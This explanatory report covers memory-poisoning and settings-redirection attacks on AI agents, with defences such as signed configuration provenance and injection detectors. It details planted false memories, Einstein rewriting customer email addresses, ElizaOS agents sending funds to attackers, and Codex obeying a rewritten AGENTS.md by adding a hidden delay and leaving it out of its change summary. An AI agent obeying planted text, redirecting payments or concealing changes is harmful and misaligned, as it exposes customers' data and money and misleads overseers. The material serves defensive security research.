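| A false record of a past success | Standing save policy | 73.33% × 35.45% = 26.0% | 31.67% × 11.72% = 3.7% |
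| A task that leaves a false step in a skill | Experience into procedure | 58.33% × 61.67% = 36.0% | Not applicable |

The fake WiFi login address is one of the plausible false facts, a class of 600 cases. HERMES saved the false statement, and it affected a later answer, in about 27% of cases in this class, compared with about 0.5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues also report averages across the two agents, 50.46% for writing and 41.05% for recall, but these don't describe either agent well.

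Both agents used the same model, so the model alone can't explain the gap. Dash and colleagues attribute it to memory design. HERMES has a more permissive save policy and compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text easily reaches. It also copies its saved memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, so a planted entry is in the model's context even without a search. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. This explanation fits the results, particularly for commands that wait for the user to agree, which OpenClaw saved in 67.89% of cases and then mostly failed to use. But Dash and colleagues compared two complete agents and didn't change one feature at a time, so the results don't show how much each feature contributed.

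The 27% isn't a success rate for false addresses specifically, because the same class includes false statements about the user, such as an email claiming that the user wants to skip authentication steps. Attackers' goals in the benchmark range from stealing credentials to biasing recommendations, and Dash and colleagues don't break the results down by goal. Their example of an attacker's address for downloading configuration is in another class, false records of past success, where the figures are 26.0% and 3.7%. Each later question was also chosen to be related to the planted statement, so the rates apply to sessions in which the entry was relevant and would be lower across all of an agent's work.

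The benchmark also differs from real use. Dash and colleagues tested only one model. They gave the agents emails, Slack messages and web pages as a labelled block of text, rather than having them fetch the material, and told them to treat it as untrusted. That instruction could have made the agents more cautious than they would be in practice, but it's hard to say by how much because there was no comparison without it.

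### What later experiments add

Besides Zang and colleagues, three other groups ran similar experiments in 2026. The earliest were Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, in *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026). They planted false memories through documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then tested whether the memories affected later conversations and agent tasks. One of their examples is a planted preference for uploading exported files to an outside address, which is close to a false stored endpoint.

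In July 2026, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (*When Agents Remember Too Much*) tested an attack called GhostWriter on assistants that handle email and calendars. In their main example, the attacker sends an email falsely claiming that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. This has the same structure as a redirected refund, although an email address isn't strictly an endpoint.

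In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (November 2026) followed agents through long series of tasks after a single exposure to hostile text. In their example, an agent without memory might leak one invoice after reading a malicious email, but an agent that stores the email's instruction as a user preference may leak every later invoice too.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Models | Main result |
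|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, May | 700 pairs of a document and a planted goal | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3–66% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on related agent tasks |
| Torres and colleagues, July | 16 email and calendar scenarios on five memory designs | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B | Agents saved about 98% of planted entries and acted on about 60% |
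| Zang and colleagues, September | 300 tasks on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system | GPT-5.4 in the main test | 73.4% success, against 0.35% with nothing planted |
| Yang and colleagues, November | 155 series of sessions on five memory systems | GPT-5.6-Luna, with three others in part of the study | Planted text affected 7.8–21.0% of later tasks, and 9.3–46.3% after tuning |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because each group counted something different. Pulipaka and colleagues required the planted memory to survive every stage, while Torres and colleagues give separate figures for saving the memory and acting on it. Zang and colleagues asked one later question on the subject the attacker had chosen, and Yang and colleagues counted every task after the exposure.

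Most agents saved planted entries readily. When the models in *Hidden in Memory* controlled their own memory, GPT-5.4 saved 97.0% of the entries meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% and was more likely than the other models to refuse explicitly. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that the surrounding software had a large effect. GPT-5.5 saved almost everything when they presented documents and memory tools in the style of OpenAI's products, and less when they used Anthropic's or Google's style. Entries meant to send out data were among the harder ones to plant, which is mildly reassuring in the refund agent's case.

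Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some attacks on the companies' public websites, and 24 out of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had chosen these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results show that real products are vulnerable, but not how often such attacks usually work. Comparing Claude's result with its 6.5% would be misleading.

Whether the agent acts on a saved entry depends heavily on the later task. In *Hidden in Memory*, attacks succeeded in 3–66% of agent tasks related to the planted entry, depending on the model, and in 0–5% of unrelated ones. The low rate on unrelated tasks may not hinder an attacker much, because a false refund address only needs to work when the agent sends a refund.

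The same pattern helps explain an apparent conflict between the two most recent studies. Yang and colleagues gave some agents a history of about 48 harmless sessions before the attack, and the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Zang and colleagues filled the memory with 3,000 harmless entries, and their attack still succeeded in 59–69% of cases. They had tuned their text to be retrieved by questions on a chosen subject and then asked such a question, whereas most of the later tasks in Yang and colleagues' study had little to do with the attacker's goal. Even so, in the memory system with the 5.3% figure, the attacker achieved that goal at least once in 45% of the runs, and one success may be enough when the planted text is a payment address.

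A longer history didn't affect all memory systems equally. Letta, which always keeps a small core of notes in front of the model, was among the most vulnerable to tuned attacks when its memory started empty, but after the 48 harmless sessions the attacks affected none of its later tasks. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing notes influence what gets added to the core. Graphiti, which stores relations between people and things, sometimes kept the hostile text word for word but left it out of its search results. In both systems, an investigator who found a planted entry in storage would still have to check whether it reached the model.

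The form of an agent's memory also affects how often it acts on planted entries. ExpeL, the agent least vulnerable to GhostWriter, acted on 28–63% of them, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples of earlier work, with less authority than facts. The advantage disappeared with a standard prompt injection, which ExpeL obeyed 92% of the time while most of the other agents ignored it. A memory design that makes an agent less likely to use a planted address may therefore still leave it open to injected commands.

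An agent that acts on a planted entry may also copy the false information into its record of the session. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. With tuned attacks, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one later copy. Deleting the note that the refund agent made from the original email might therefore leave the false address in its records of the kettle refund and every refund since.

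Zang and colleagues reran the attacks from two of the other studies and got much lower figures. Agents acted on the planted entry in 35.7% of cases with the attack from *Hidden in Memory* and in 32.0% with GhostWriter. Their agents read the hostile text among several search results and had 1,000 competing memories, some of which contained the correct answer. Researchers may also put less effort into tuning a rival's attack than their own. Zang and colleagues' own attack still worked in 58–64% of cases on combinations of agent, memory system and model that they hadn't used to develop it. This matters because a real attacker often won't know what software the victim uses. But the tasks came from general tests of memory, and they report no separate result for addresses.

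### What it means to say that an agent "believes" its configuration

Torres and colleagues write that the agent follows the hostile entry "believing the memory to be trusted", and people often describe a redirected agent as believing it is following its own configuration. For the products in the previous section, this can only be a figure of speech, because the code that read the address had no representation of whether the address was correct.

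When the address is in a memory note, the phrase could mean that the model gives the note as its reason for using the address. In Unit 42's demonstration, the assistant wrote out a plan before acting, and the plan included steps from the attacker's stored instructions. This single example doesn't show that the model classified those instructions as configuration. None of the studies above reports how often a model named a planted entry as its reason for an action. Such a count would have limited value, because a model's stated reason may not identify what caused the action.

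Comparing cases with and without the planted text gives better evidence of the cause. In tests by Zang and colleagues, agents did what the attacker wanted in 73.4% of cases with the planted text and 0.35% without it. This shows that the memory changed the agents' behaviour, whatever the model believes.

"Believes" could also mean that the model acts on the entry because it doesn't know where the entry came from. If so, showing the model the origin should change what it does. Zang and colleagues marked memories from outside tools as untrusted and had the agent give them less weight when planning. The attack's success rate fell from 67–73% to 51–56%. Ignorance of the source therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Because the test made both changes at once, the fall may owe more to the reduced weight than to the information about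 the source.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the same idea when models save memories. They put markers around outside text to label it as untrusted and added a strict reminder not to form memories from it. For entries meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5's write rate fell from 91.5% to 2.0%, but GPT-5.4's fell only from 97.0% to 70.0%. These two models from the same company differ so much that it is hard to generalize about how models respond to a known source. Here too the label came with an instruction, so the models may have responded to being told not to save.

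The same researchers examined the internal activity of six models and trained simple classifiers to separate harmless documents from ones containing an attack. The best classifiers did this very well, but they picked up differences in how the models processed documents that contained attack instructions. A plain note with a false address in a later session contains no such instructions. The results therefore don't show that the models knew about the deception and went along with it.

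A more direct test would give a model the same address twice, once with the email named as its source and once without, change nothing else, and compare where the requests go. None of these studies describes such a test.

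## What is exposed: tokens, customer records and payment data

Once a false address is in an agent's settings or memory, the damage depends on what the agent sends to that address. One redirected refund request gives the attacker the retailer's token but only one customer's details, and the refund money may not move.

### What a stolen token allows

A token lets its holder do only what its permissions allow. Backslash Security examined a test credential and found that the token a developer gets by signing in to Claude Code has five permissions. Four of them let the holder act as that developer to run the model, read the account profile, upload files and open new Claude Code sessions. The fifth concerns MCP servers, and Anthropic doesn't document it. Backslash concluded from other Anthropic documentation that this permission gives no access to MCP servers on the developer's own machine.

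When the developer signs in, Claude Code also requests permission to create API keys, but Anthropic doesn't grant it. This limits the damage, because a thief who could create keys might keep access after the developer cancelled the stolen token.

For unattended scheduled jobs, Anthropic offers a narrower automation token. When Backslash tried one on the part of Anthropic's service that manages an account's keys, the server rejected it. An attacker who controls the agent's settings can't change that, because the check happens on Anthropic's side. Backslash therefore recommends the automation token for such jobs, which is sensible advice for something like the refund agent. The size of the benefit is unclear, because Backslash did not run the same test with the sign-in token and does not list the automation token's permissions. A thief could also use a stolen automation token, since Anthropic's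 service accepted one when the researchers replayed it.

A stolen API key can expose other people's work. Anthropic lets a team group its keys and files in a shared workspace, and the files belong to the workspace, whichever key uploaded them. Donenfeld and Vanunu set up a workspace with two keys to test what a thief could reach with one of them. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can't download files they have uploaded, but the researchers found a way around this. They concluded that one stolen key gives full read and write access to every file in the workspace, including colleagues' files. The thief could also delete files, add false ones, fill the 100 GB storage allowance or use up the team's credit until its work stopped.

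One developer's mistake can expose a team's documents. The fixes Check Point describes did not change what someone can access with a stolen key.

### What stolen model access is worth

The best-documented loss of a model key happened another way. A researcher at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran agents on a personal cloud server (METR, 2026). The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault in its AI-written software silently switched the login off. In March 2026 an attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000.

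The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is the value of the usage, not an amount METR paid. The free credits also help explain why the misuse went unnoticed for three weeks. The key had no spending limit, and at the time METR could not set one on keys of this type. Staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and not all of them could see on the internal dashboard which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding its limits. A retailer that pays for its model usage would probably notice sooner. METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information, since the key worked only for publicly available models.

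Criminals now build products that run on such keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool, found by the security company Bitsight, whose buyers supply stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys and a list of targets. The owner of each key pays for the attacks. The seller claims more than a thousand findings, which Bitsight could not verify.

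According to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, some operators of infostealers (malicious programs that copy passwords and similar data from infected computers) now also collect the configuration files of coding assistants, which may contain unencrypted API keys and model routing settings. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported this finding in September 2026 in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Average prices for accounts with AI services more than doubled on criminal marketplaces during the year.

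Model routing settings determine where an agent sends its prompts, so these thieves are copying the kind of file that a redirection attack would alter. Mitchell's article mentions no changed model address, but a program that can read a user's settings file can often write to it as well. Google found one criminal group, UNC6780, planting configuration files that made coding assistants run its scripts. The same group collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026).

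Google also found a criminal server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. That number is weak evidence of how much is stolen through altered settings files, because Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a system that scanned other organisations' infrastructure for weaknesses and collected what it found.

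Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (October 2026) reports that Symantec, a security company, found an infostealer that takes credential and settings files belonging to Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and several other AI tools. Earlier versions ignored AI tools. Symantec compares a stolen AI key to stolen card data because a thief can resell it or spend on it directly. It adds that, unlike a card number, the key may also lead to the developer's code repositories and cloud services.

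An infostealer takes whatever is on the machine at that moment. The security vendor Gen Digital points out that an agent's local files may contain both tokens and past conversations, so the thief can also learn what the account is used for. A redirected request contains less, but the attacker keeps receiving requests for as long as the false address stays in place.

### Cancelling a token

A stolen token is the easiest of these losses to stop, because its owner can usually cancel it and get a new one. However, the retailer has to correct the false address in its settings, or at least switch off the agent, before replacing the token. Otherwise, the next refund request will send the new token to the attacker.

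Cancellation also depends on somebody knowing about the theft. Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) quotes Alon Gal of the security company Hudson Rock, who says that stolen logins stay useful because many services don't promptly reset them or end open sessions. For $10, the marketplace that his company studied offered data from a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, probably one at the front desk, including 11 saved passwords and 574 browser cookies. Okta, which sells login software, examined another batch of stolen data, from 5,871 infected machines, that someone had given away on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026.

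A redirected token is even less likely to prompt a reset, because there is no infected machine to find. Backslash therefore advises developers to sign in again whenever they suspect a redirection.

Cancelling the token doesn't undo what the thief has already done with it. The thief still has any files they copied from a workspace, and any false files they added are still there.

### Customer records

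A redirected request to the AI provider exposes more than a redirected refund, since it contains the conversation so far and any documents the agent has looked up. The attacker can use these details to write the customer a convincing message, for example about "your broken lamp". A stolen token can be replaced, and people can change an email address with some trouble, but they can't change what they bought or where they were living at the time.

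A customer record can also become a stored destination itself, because companies use the address in the record to decide where to send messages. The security company Zenity demonstrated this in August 2025 on Salesforce Einstein, an AI assistant built into Salesforce's customer database. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes the attack:

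1. The attacker gets a record containing hidden instructions into the company's customer database. According to a post by Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury, filling in a form on the company's website was enough.
2. A sales employee asks Einstein a routine question, such as what the latest cases are.
3. Einstein reads the planted record along with the others and follows its instructions.
4. Einstein replaces all the customers' email addresses with addresses on a domain that the attacker controls.
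5. The company's later messages to its customers go to the attacker.

Each new address contained the original one in encoded form, so the attacker could tell whom each message was meant for and could have forwarded it to the right customer. Neither side would then have had an obvious reason to suspect anything.

When Einstein edited the records, it was carrying out a false task, but every email afterwards was a genuine message sent to a false stored address, as in a redirected request. The false address was in the customer data, so an engineer who checked every settings file and environment variable would have found them all correct. The company's other software, including programs with no AI, would have used the same records.

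Salesforce told the news site SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, about a month before the demonstration. The Decoder's article names no company that lost data this way. An affected company could have repaired its records fairly easily with a backup or a way to decode the addresses, but it could not have recalled messages it had already sent. The attacker could have used any invoices or password-reset links in those messages to reach other accounts.

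### The duty to notify

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts both unlawful alteration and unauthorised disclosure of personal data as breaches. Changing the addresses would therefore be a breach even if the company had not yet sent any messages.

Article 33 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, requires a company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible. The company is exempt if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72 hours to 96 and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

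A company doesn't have to tell the people affected if it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encrypting it. The refund agent's encryption wouldn't exempt the retailer, because the attacker's server can decrypt the requests.

The 72 hours begin only when the company becomes aware of the breach, so a retailer whose refunds the attacker relays could lose records for months before the deadline starts to run. The rule gets information to customers quickly after the company discovers a breach, but it doesn't help the company discover it sooner.

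### Card data and changed payees

Payment data exposes the retailer to two kinds of theft. An attacker can get a card number and spend with it elsewhere, or change the payee so that the retailer's own system sends the money to the wrong account. In the second case, the attacker never sees a card number.

A redirected refund request doesn't have to include customer records or card details. The request in the example identifies the order, and the processor already has the card on file. If the attacker doesn't forward the request, no money moves and the customer eventually complains. The greater danger is exposure of the processor's token, which the attacker might use to issue refunds or look up other payments, depending on the token's permissions.

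Card numbers can get into an agent's requests when a customer pastes one into a chat or a company gives its agent a card to buy things with. The main rules for handling them are in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies' joint council maintains. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, forbids merchants to keep the full contents of the magnetic stripe or its equivalent on the chip, the three- or four-digit security code, or the PIN once the bank has authorised a payment, even in encrypted form. Merchants may store the card number if they need it, but they must make it unreadable.

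If a customer types a security code into the chat and the agent saves it to long-term memory, the retailer is storing data that these rules forbid it to keep after the payment, even though no employee decided to store it. The rules reduce what a thief can find in old files, but they give much less protection against redirection, because the attacker receives the data while the agent is using it. PCI DSS also requires encryption when card numbers cross public networks, but a request to an attacker's server with a valid certificate may well meet that requirement.

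Banks can cancel a stolen card number and issue a new one, and cardholders can dispute payments they did not make. If a stored payee is changed, the resulting payment may be much harder to reverse, especially if it is in cryptocurrency.

### The ElizaOS experiments

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested attacks that change the payee on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media (*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, 2025). According to the paper, agents built with ElizaOS managed more than $25 million. The framework keeps the wallet's private keys away from the model, so the attacker could not get them by asking, but the model still decides when to make a transfer and fills in the recipient.

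The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. They replied to the agent's post on X with a request to send a small sum to their address, and the agent sent it, first on a test network with worthless currency and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. The attack failed when the researchers marked outside text as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

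Planting a false memory got past that defence. On the chat service Discord, a researcher sent the agent a message that contained a made-up conversation history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When another user later asked the same agent for a transfer on X, the money went to the attacker's address. The false memory affected both users because the agent kept a single memory for everyone on every platform. This transfer took place on a test network, and the experiment with real money did not use planted memory.

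In a third test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the memory database of an agent for the Cosmos network. When a user asked for a transfer and gave the recipient's address, the agent sent the money to the attacker instead. This attack is harder to carry out because it needs access to the database, but the outcome is worse than in the refund example, where the agent had no other address to go by.

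In all three tests the agent submitted its transfer to the genuine blockchain network but with the wrong recipient, so strictly speaking the requests were not redirected. The difference hardly matters to the owner of the money, and the loss is worse in one way because nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer.

To measure how often models follow such memories, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attacks, and ran its multi-step tasks on four models from 2024 and early 2025. Planted memories succeeded more often than prompt injections on every model. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the most advanced reasoning model tested, prompt injections almost never worked, but planted memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases.

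That figure doesn't account for everything a real attacker has to do. The benchmark put the false memory straight into the model's input, labelled as a summary of earlier work, so the attacker did not have to get the agent to save or retrieve it. The attacks also included goals other than changing a payee, such as changing a vote. Still, Torres and colleagues found a broadly similar rate with newer models in 2026, so the weakness doesn't seem limited to the older ones.

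### Whether asking the user helps

Patlan and colleagues also told the models to ask for the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. The instruction helped against prompt injection but much less against planted memories. d'Oleire Uquillas explains in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit* that the agent would ask for permission but offer the attacker's address as the default. A user who expects a payment to go out is likely to approve it without checking the long address.

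Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* reports a response from ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, and Patlan's reply. Walters said administrators can require validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment. Patlan replied that this doesn't stop the attack, which starts no payments of its own but redirects an authorised administrator's transfer to the attacker. Patlan seems right about controls that check only who ordered the payment. The objection wouldn't apply to a control that compared the recipient with a separately stored list, or to a person who actually read the address.

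Training reduced the attacks' success more than instructions did. After the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on blockchain tasks that included planted memories, the attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test used only 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks similar to those in the training data, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a larger agent on longer jobs.

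### The refund agent's losses, with numbers

The retailer's loss of customer records depends on whether the attacker is collecting redirected refunds or holds a token for the customer database. In the first case:

records lost = refunds per hour × hours until somebody corrects the address

Suppose the agent handles 30 refunds an hour, day and night, each for a different customer, and the retailer has two million customers on file. Suppose also that a thief with a database token can copy 100 records a second. These numbers are invented but not extreme for a large shop.

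| Time until the retailer stops the loss | Records from redirected refunds | Records copied with a database token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 360,000 |
| 1 day | 720 | 2,000,000 (all of them) |
| 1 week | 5,040 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 weeks, as in METR's case | 15,120 | 2,000,000 |

An attacker with the database token can copy the whole database in about five and a half hours, while redirected refunds would take more than seven years to expose as many records. The retailer should therefore worry more about the token in each request's header, and about which stored address an attacker changes, than about the request's contents. A false address for the payment processor exposes the processor's token. The attacker gets the database token only if the database's own address is false, or if the agent uses one token for both services.

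The right-hand column is also a worst case. The database may accept connections only from the retailer's network, which would make the token useless to an outsider. It may limit each caller to one record a second, in which case copying everything would take about 23 days. Or the token may only allow looking up one order at a time, by number, so the thief can't request a full list.

Suppose the agent pays refunds by bank transfer, averaging $50 each, and a planted memory changes the payee on all of them to the attacker's account. The retailer loses $1,500 an hour. If customers wait five days before complaining, the attacker receives $180,000 in 3,600 payments, though a bank might well question so many payments to one account sooner. An attacker who takes the money therefore has a few days, while one who only copies the records and relays the refunds can continue until somebody checks the address.

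Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the retailer would also have to tell the authority, where possible, roughly how many people and records the breach affected. It could count the redirected refunds in its refund log, but only if it knew when the address had changed.

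## Checking where a setting came from

An ordinary settings file holds only current values, so it doesn't show when an address changed. Configuration provenance is a record of who wrote a setting, when, through which channel, and who approved it. A harness that checks this record before using an address can also stop a redirected refund before it is sent, which helps the retailer more than counting the redirected refunds accurately afterwards.

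### The reasoning behind a trusted address

A harness sends the refund without weighing any reasons. Its designers still relied on some, and they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The address is in the place where the agent keeps its settings.
2. Only authorised people write to that place.
3. Nobody has changed the address since somebody approved it.
4. The approval covered sending this data to this address.

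If all four are true, the agent may send the request. The harness usually confirms only the first, by finding an address where it expects one. The others need separate checks, because any one of them can be false while the rest are true. For example, an authorised engineer may write an address that somebody else later alters, or a user may approve a project without knowing that it contains an address.

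### Who wrote the address

A program can write to an agent's settings as easily as the agent's owner can, as Cisco demonstrated on Claude Code. A user asked Claude Code to set up a project and accepted its offer to install the packages the project needed, but the installation ran a hostile script. The script overwrote the memory notes of every project on the machine and the settings file that applies to all of them. It also edited the shell's start-up file so that automatic memory would come back on even if the user had switched it off.

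Cisco researchers planted bad advice in the notes that Claude Code stores. At the time of the test, Claude Code put the first 200 lines of those notes into the model's standing instructions. When the researchers asked the altered agent where to store an API key, it recommended a source file that developers share with one another and gave no warning. A script with the same access could change a base URL, as the malicious package "anthropic-setup" did.

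Anthropic took the notes out of the standing instructions in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, and that scripts running under that account can change settings and memories by design. This policy is defensible, and operating systems mostly follow it too. But it lets anyone whose script the user runs change Claude Code's settings. Recording who wrote each setting in the same folder wouldn't help, since the script could rewrite that record too.

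Sometimes the agent itself writes the altered setting. SecurityWeek reports that the security team Aim Labs found a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent (CVE-2025-54135, severity 8.6). Cursor let its agent create the file that lists MCP servers without asking the user. Hostile text that reached the agent could therefore lead it to add a server of the attacker's choice, which Cursor would then start. The agent had the user's permissions, so checking the change against a list of authorised users would not have blocked it.

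The record of a setting needs to show how it was written as well as which account wrote it, because the same username appears whether an engineer typed the address, an installer wrote it or the agent did. A retailer could then configure its harness to accept its payment processor's address only from the system that releases reviewed code. The record has to be stored where neither the agent nor the user's ordinary programs can change it.

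### An instruction file that a package rewrote

Shared instructions are also stored settings, and in the refund example they may contain the address. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md to learn a project's conventions and treats it as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security team changed that file through a dependency, a package of outside code that a project uses.

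The team wrote a malicious package, added it to a small sample program, and had a developer ask Codex to change the program's greeting. When Codex built the program, the package's code ran, detected that it was inside Codex, and wrote a new instruction file. Codex followed the file's instructions. It left the greeting unchanged, inserted a five-minute delay, and added a comment telling other AI tools not to mention the delay. The summary that accompanied the proposed change did not mention it.

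NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to the risk from an ordinary compromised dependency, because such a package could already do comparable harm with the help of existing AI services. OpenAI planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since the attacker must already be running code.

For the refund agent, OpenAI's reply is mostly right. A malicious package inside the harness could read the processor's token and send it off directly, without changing any stored address, so no check on the settings would stop it. The reply is weaker for a package that developers use only in testing, because that package never reaches the live system but can still steer an agent that writes the live system's code.

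A year later, new attacks worked without the package. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports research that Novee presented at the Black Hat security conference. The attacks began with a single GitHub issue, a public bug report that outsiders can file. In OpenAI's repository, an attacker's instructions could stay in a writable AGENTS.md file from one stage of an automated workflow to the next. OpenAI's argument from 2025 doesn't cover an attacker who starts with no code running. The company separated the stages and now documents the file as untrusted input. Novee warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

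A simple check of the file's origin would have caught NVIDIA's version of the attack. The false file was untracked, meaning the project's version history had no entry for it, so a harness that loaded only files with a known author would have skipped it. NVIDIA recommends restricting what agents can write and using central management tools to protect such files from changes.

### Whether the address has changed

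Cursor again provides the clearest example of failure. Each MCP server in a project's list had a name and a start command. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) shows that Cursor asked the developer to approve a server only when its name first appeared, and did not ask again if the command later changed.

An attacker could add a harmless entry to a shared Cursor project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command ran on the colleague's machine every time they opened the project. Charikov and colleagues used this flaw to gain lasting remote control of a test machine. They reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the problem, but when the researchers tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

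The tests covered commands, but an entry for a remote MCP server holds an address. An approval that depended only on the entry's name would probably have carried over to a new address in the same way.

The general remedy is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, a changed character gives a different one, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that matches. The check then runs as follows:

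1. When somebody approves the entry, the harness computes *h* = H(entry) and stores *h* with the approval.
2. Each time the harness loads the entry, it computes H(entry) again.
3. If the result equals *h*, the harness uses the entry. Otherwise it refuses until somebody approves the new contents.

Version 1.3 of Cursor behaves as if it did this, although Check Point tested it from outside and doesn't describe the code.

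An attacker who can write to the place where *h* is stored can replace the address and the hash together. A digital signature lets the harness detect this. The approver's system holds a private key and computes *s* = Sign(private key, H(entry)). The harness holds only the matching public key, which can check *s* but can't produce a new signature. Someone who takes over the refund agent's machine can change the address but can't sign the change. They might also change the harness to skip the check, so the harness's code needs the same protection as its settings.

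A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old setting. If the payment processor moved to a new server two years ago and let its old domain name lapse, an attacker could register that name and restore the old entry, whose signature is still valid. The signed text should therefore include a version number or an expiry date, and the harness should reject any entry that has expired or is older than the version it last used.

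The harness should check the address it is about to use, because a variable can override the settings file without changing the file's hash. If an entry starts a script, a hash of the entry alone would not reveal that somebody had rewritten the script.

### What the approval covered

An address can have a known author and an unbroken history even though the user never approved sending data to it. For example, Backslash Security points out that a user who accepts folder trust in Claude Code is saying that they trust the folder's code, not that they agree to send their credential to an address set in the folder. Similarly, LangSmith users who pressed "Try It" on a stranger's agent had chosen the agent, but nobody had asked them about the server it used.

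The approval should therefore specify the destination and what will be sent there, and it should lapse when either changes. Backslash Security suggests a test that an outsider can run on any agent that claims to do this. The tester points the agent at their own server and runs an ordinary command. The agent should show a prompt with the server's address before it sends any credential, and it should send none if the tester declines.

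Including the type of data matters in cases like the NordLayer one, where an assistant repeatedly sent production passwords to its usual AI service. The address was right, but nobody had approved it for passwords. The data type is harder to enforce because the harness has to inspect the body of every request as well as its destination.

### The refund agent's record

For the retailer, the whole record might have seven fields.

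| Field | Entry for the refund address |
|---|---|
| Address | The name of the processor's server |
| Author | The engineer who proposed the value |
| Channel | A reviewed code change, released by the deployment system |
| Approver | A colleague who compared the address with the processor's own documentation |
| Approved contents | Order number, customer's name, amount, processor's token |
| Version and expiry | Version 4, valid for one year |
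| Signature | Covers every field above; the agent's machine doesn't hold the private key |

If an attacker edits the address, the signature no longer matches when the harness next loads the file. The harness should then alert a named engineer through another system and stop sending refunds, so the refund for the broken lamp will be delayed.

A false alarm delays $1,500 of refunds an hour, while an unnoticed change of payee costs the retailer $1,500 an hour that it may not get back. The check is worth the delay as long as false alarms are rare, and they should be, because a payment processor seldom moves its server.

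If the retailer leaves the agent running for months and it reloads its settings during that time, a check at start-up can miss later changes, so the comparison has to happen at every load.

### Why reading the content is not enough

Memory is harder to check, because an agent saves notes all the time and no engineer reviews them. An alternative is software that reads each incoming text and blocks the hostile ones. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors, all designed for prompt injection, on their memory attacks and a set of harmless examples.

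| Detector | All attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible false entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |

The explicit attacks are the commands and the repeated claims. The last column combines plausible false facts, false records of past success and false steps in skills. Dash and colleagues don't give a separate figure for false facts.

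PromptArmor did best by a wide margin but needed the most computing power, because it runs every text through a language model with 70 billion parameters. PromptArmor still missed more than half of the plausible entries. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as hostile ones. In an inbox that receives 200 harmless emails a day, it would raise about 107 false alarms a day, compared with two for PromptArmor.

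Further training on memory attacks changed little. PIGuard detected 46.66% of plausible entries, up from 18.34%, but it caught slightly fewer explicit attacks and flagged 5.33% of harmless texts, up from 0.33%. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 67.67% to 61.60% after the researchers adapted it.

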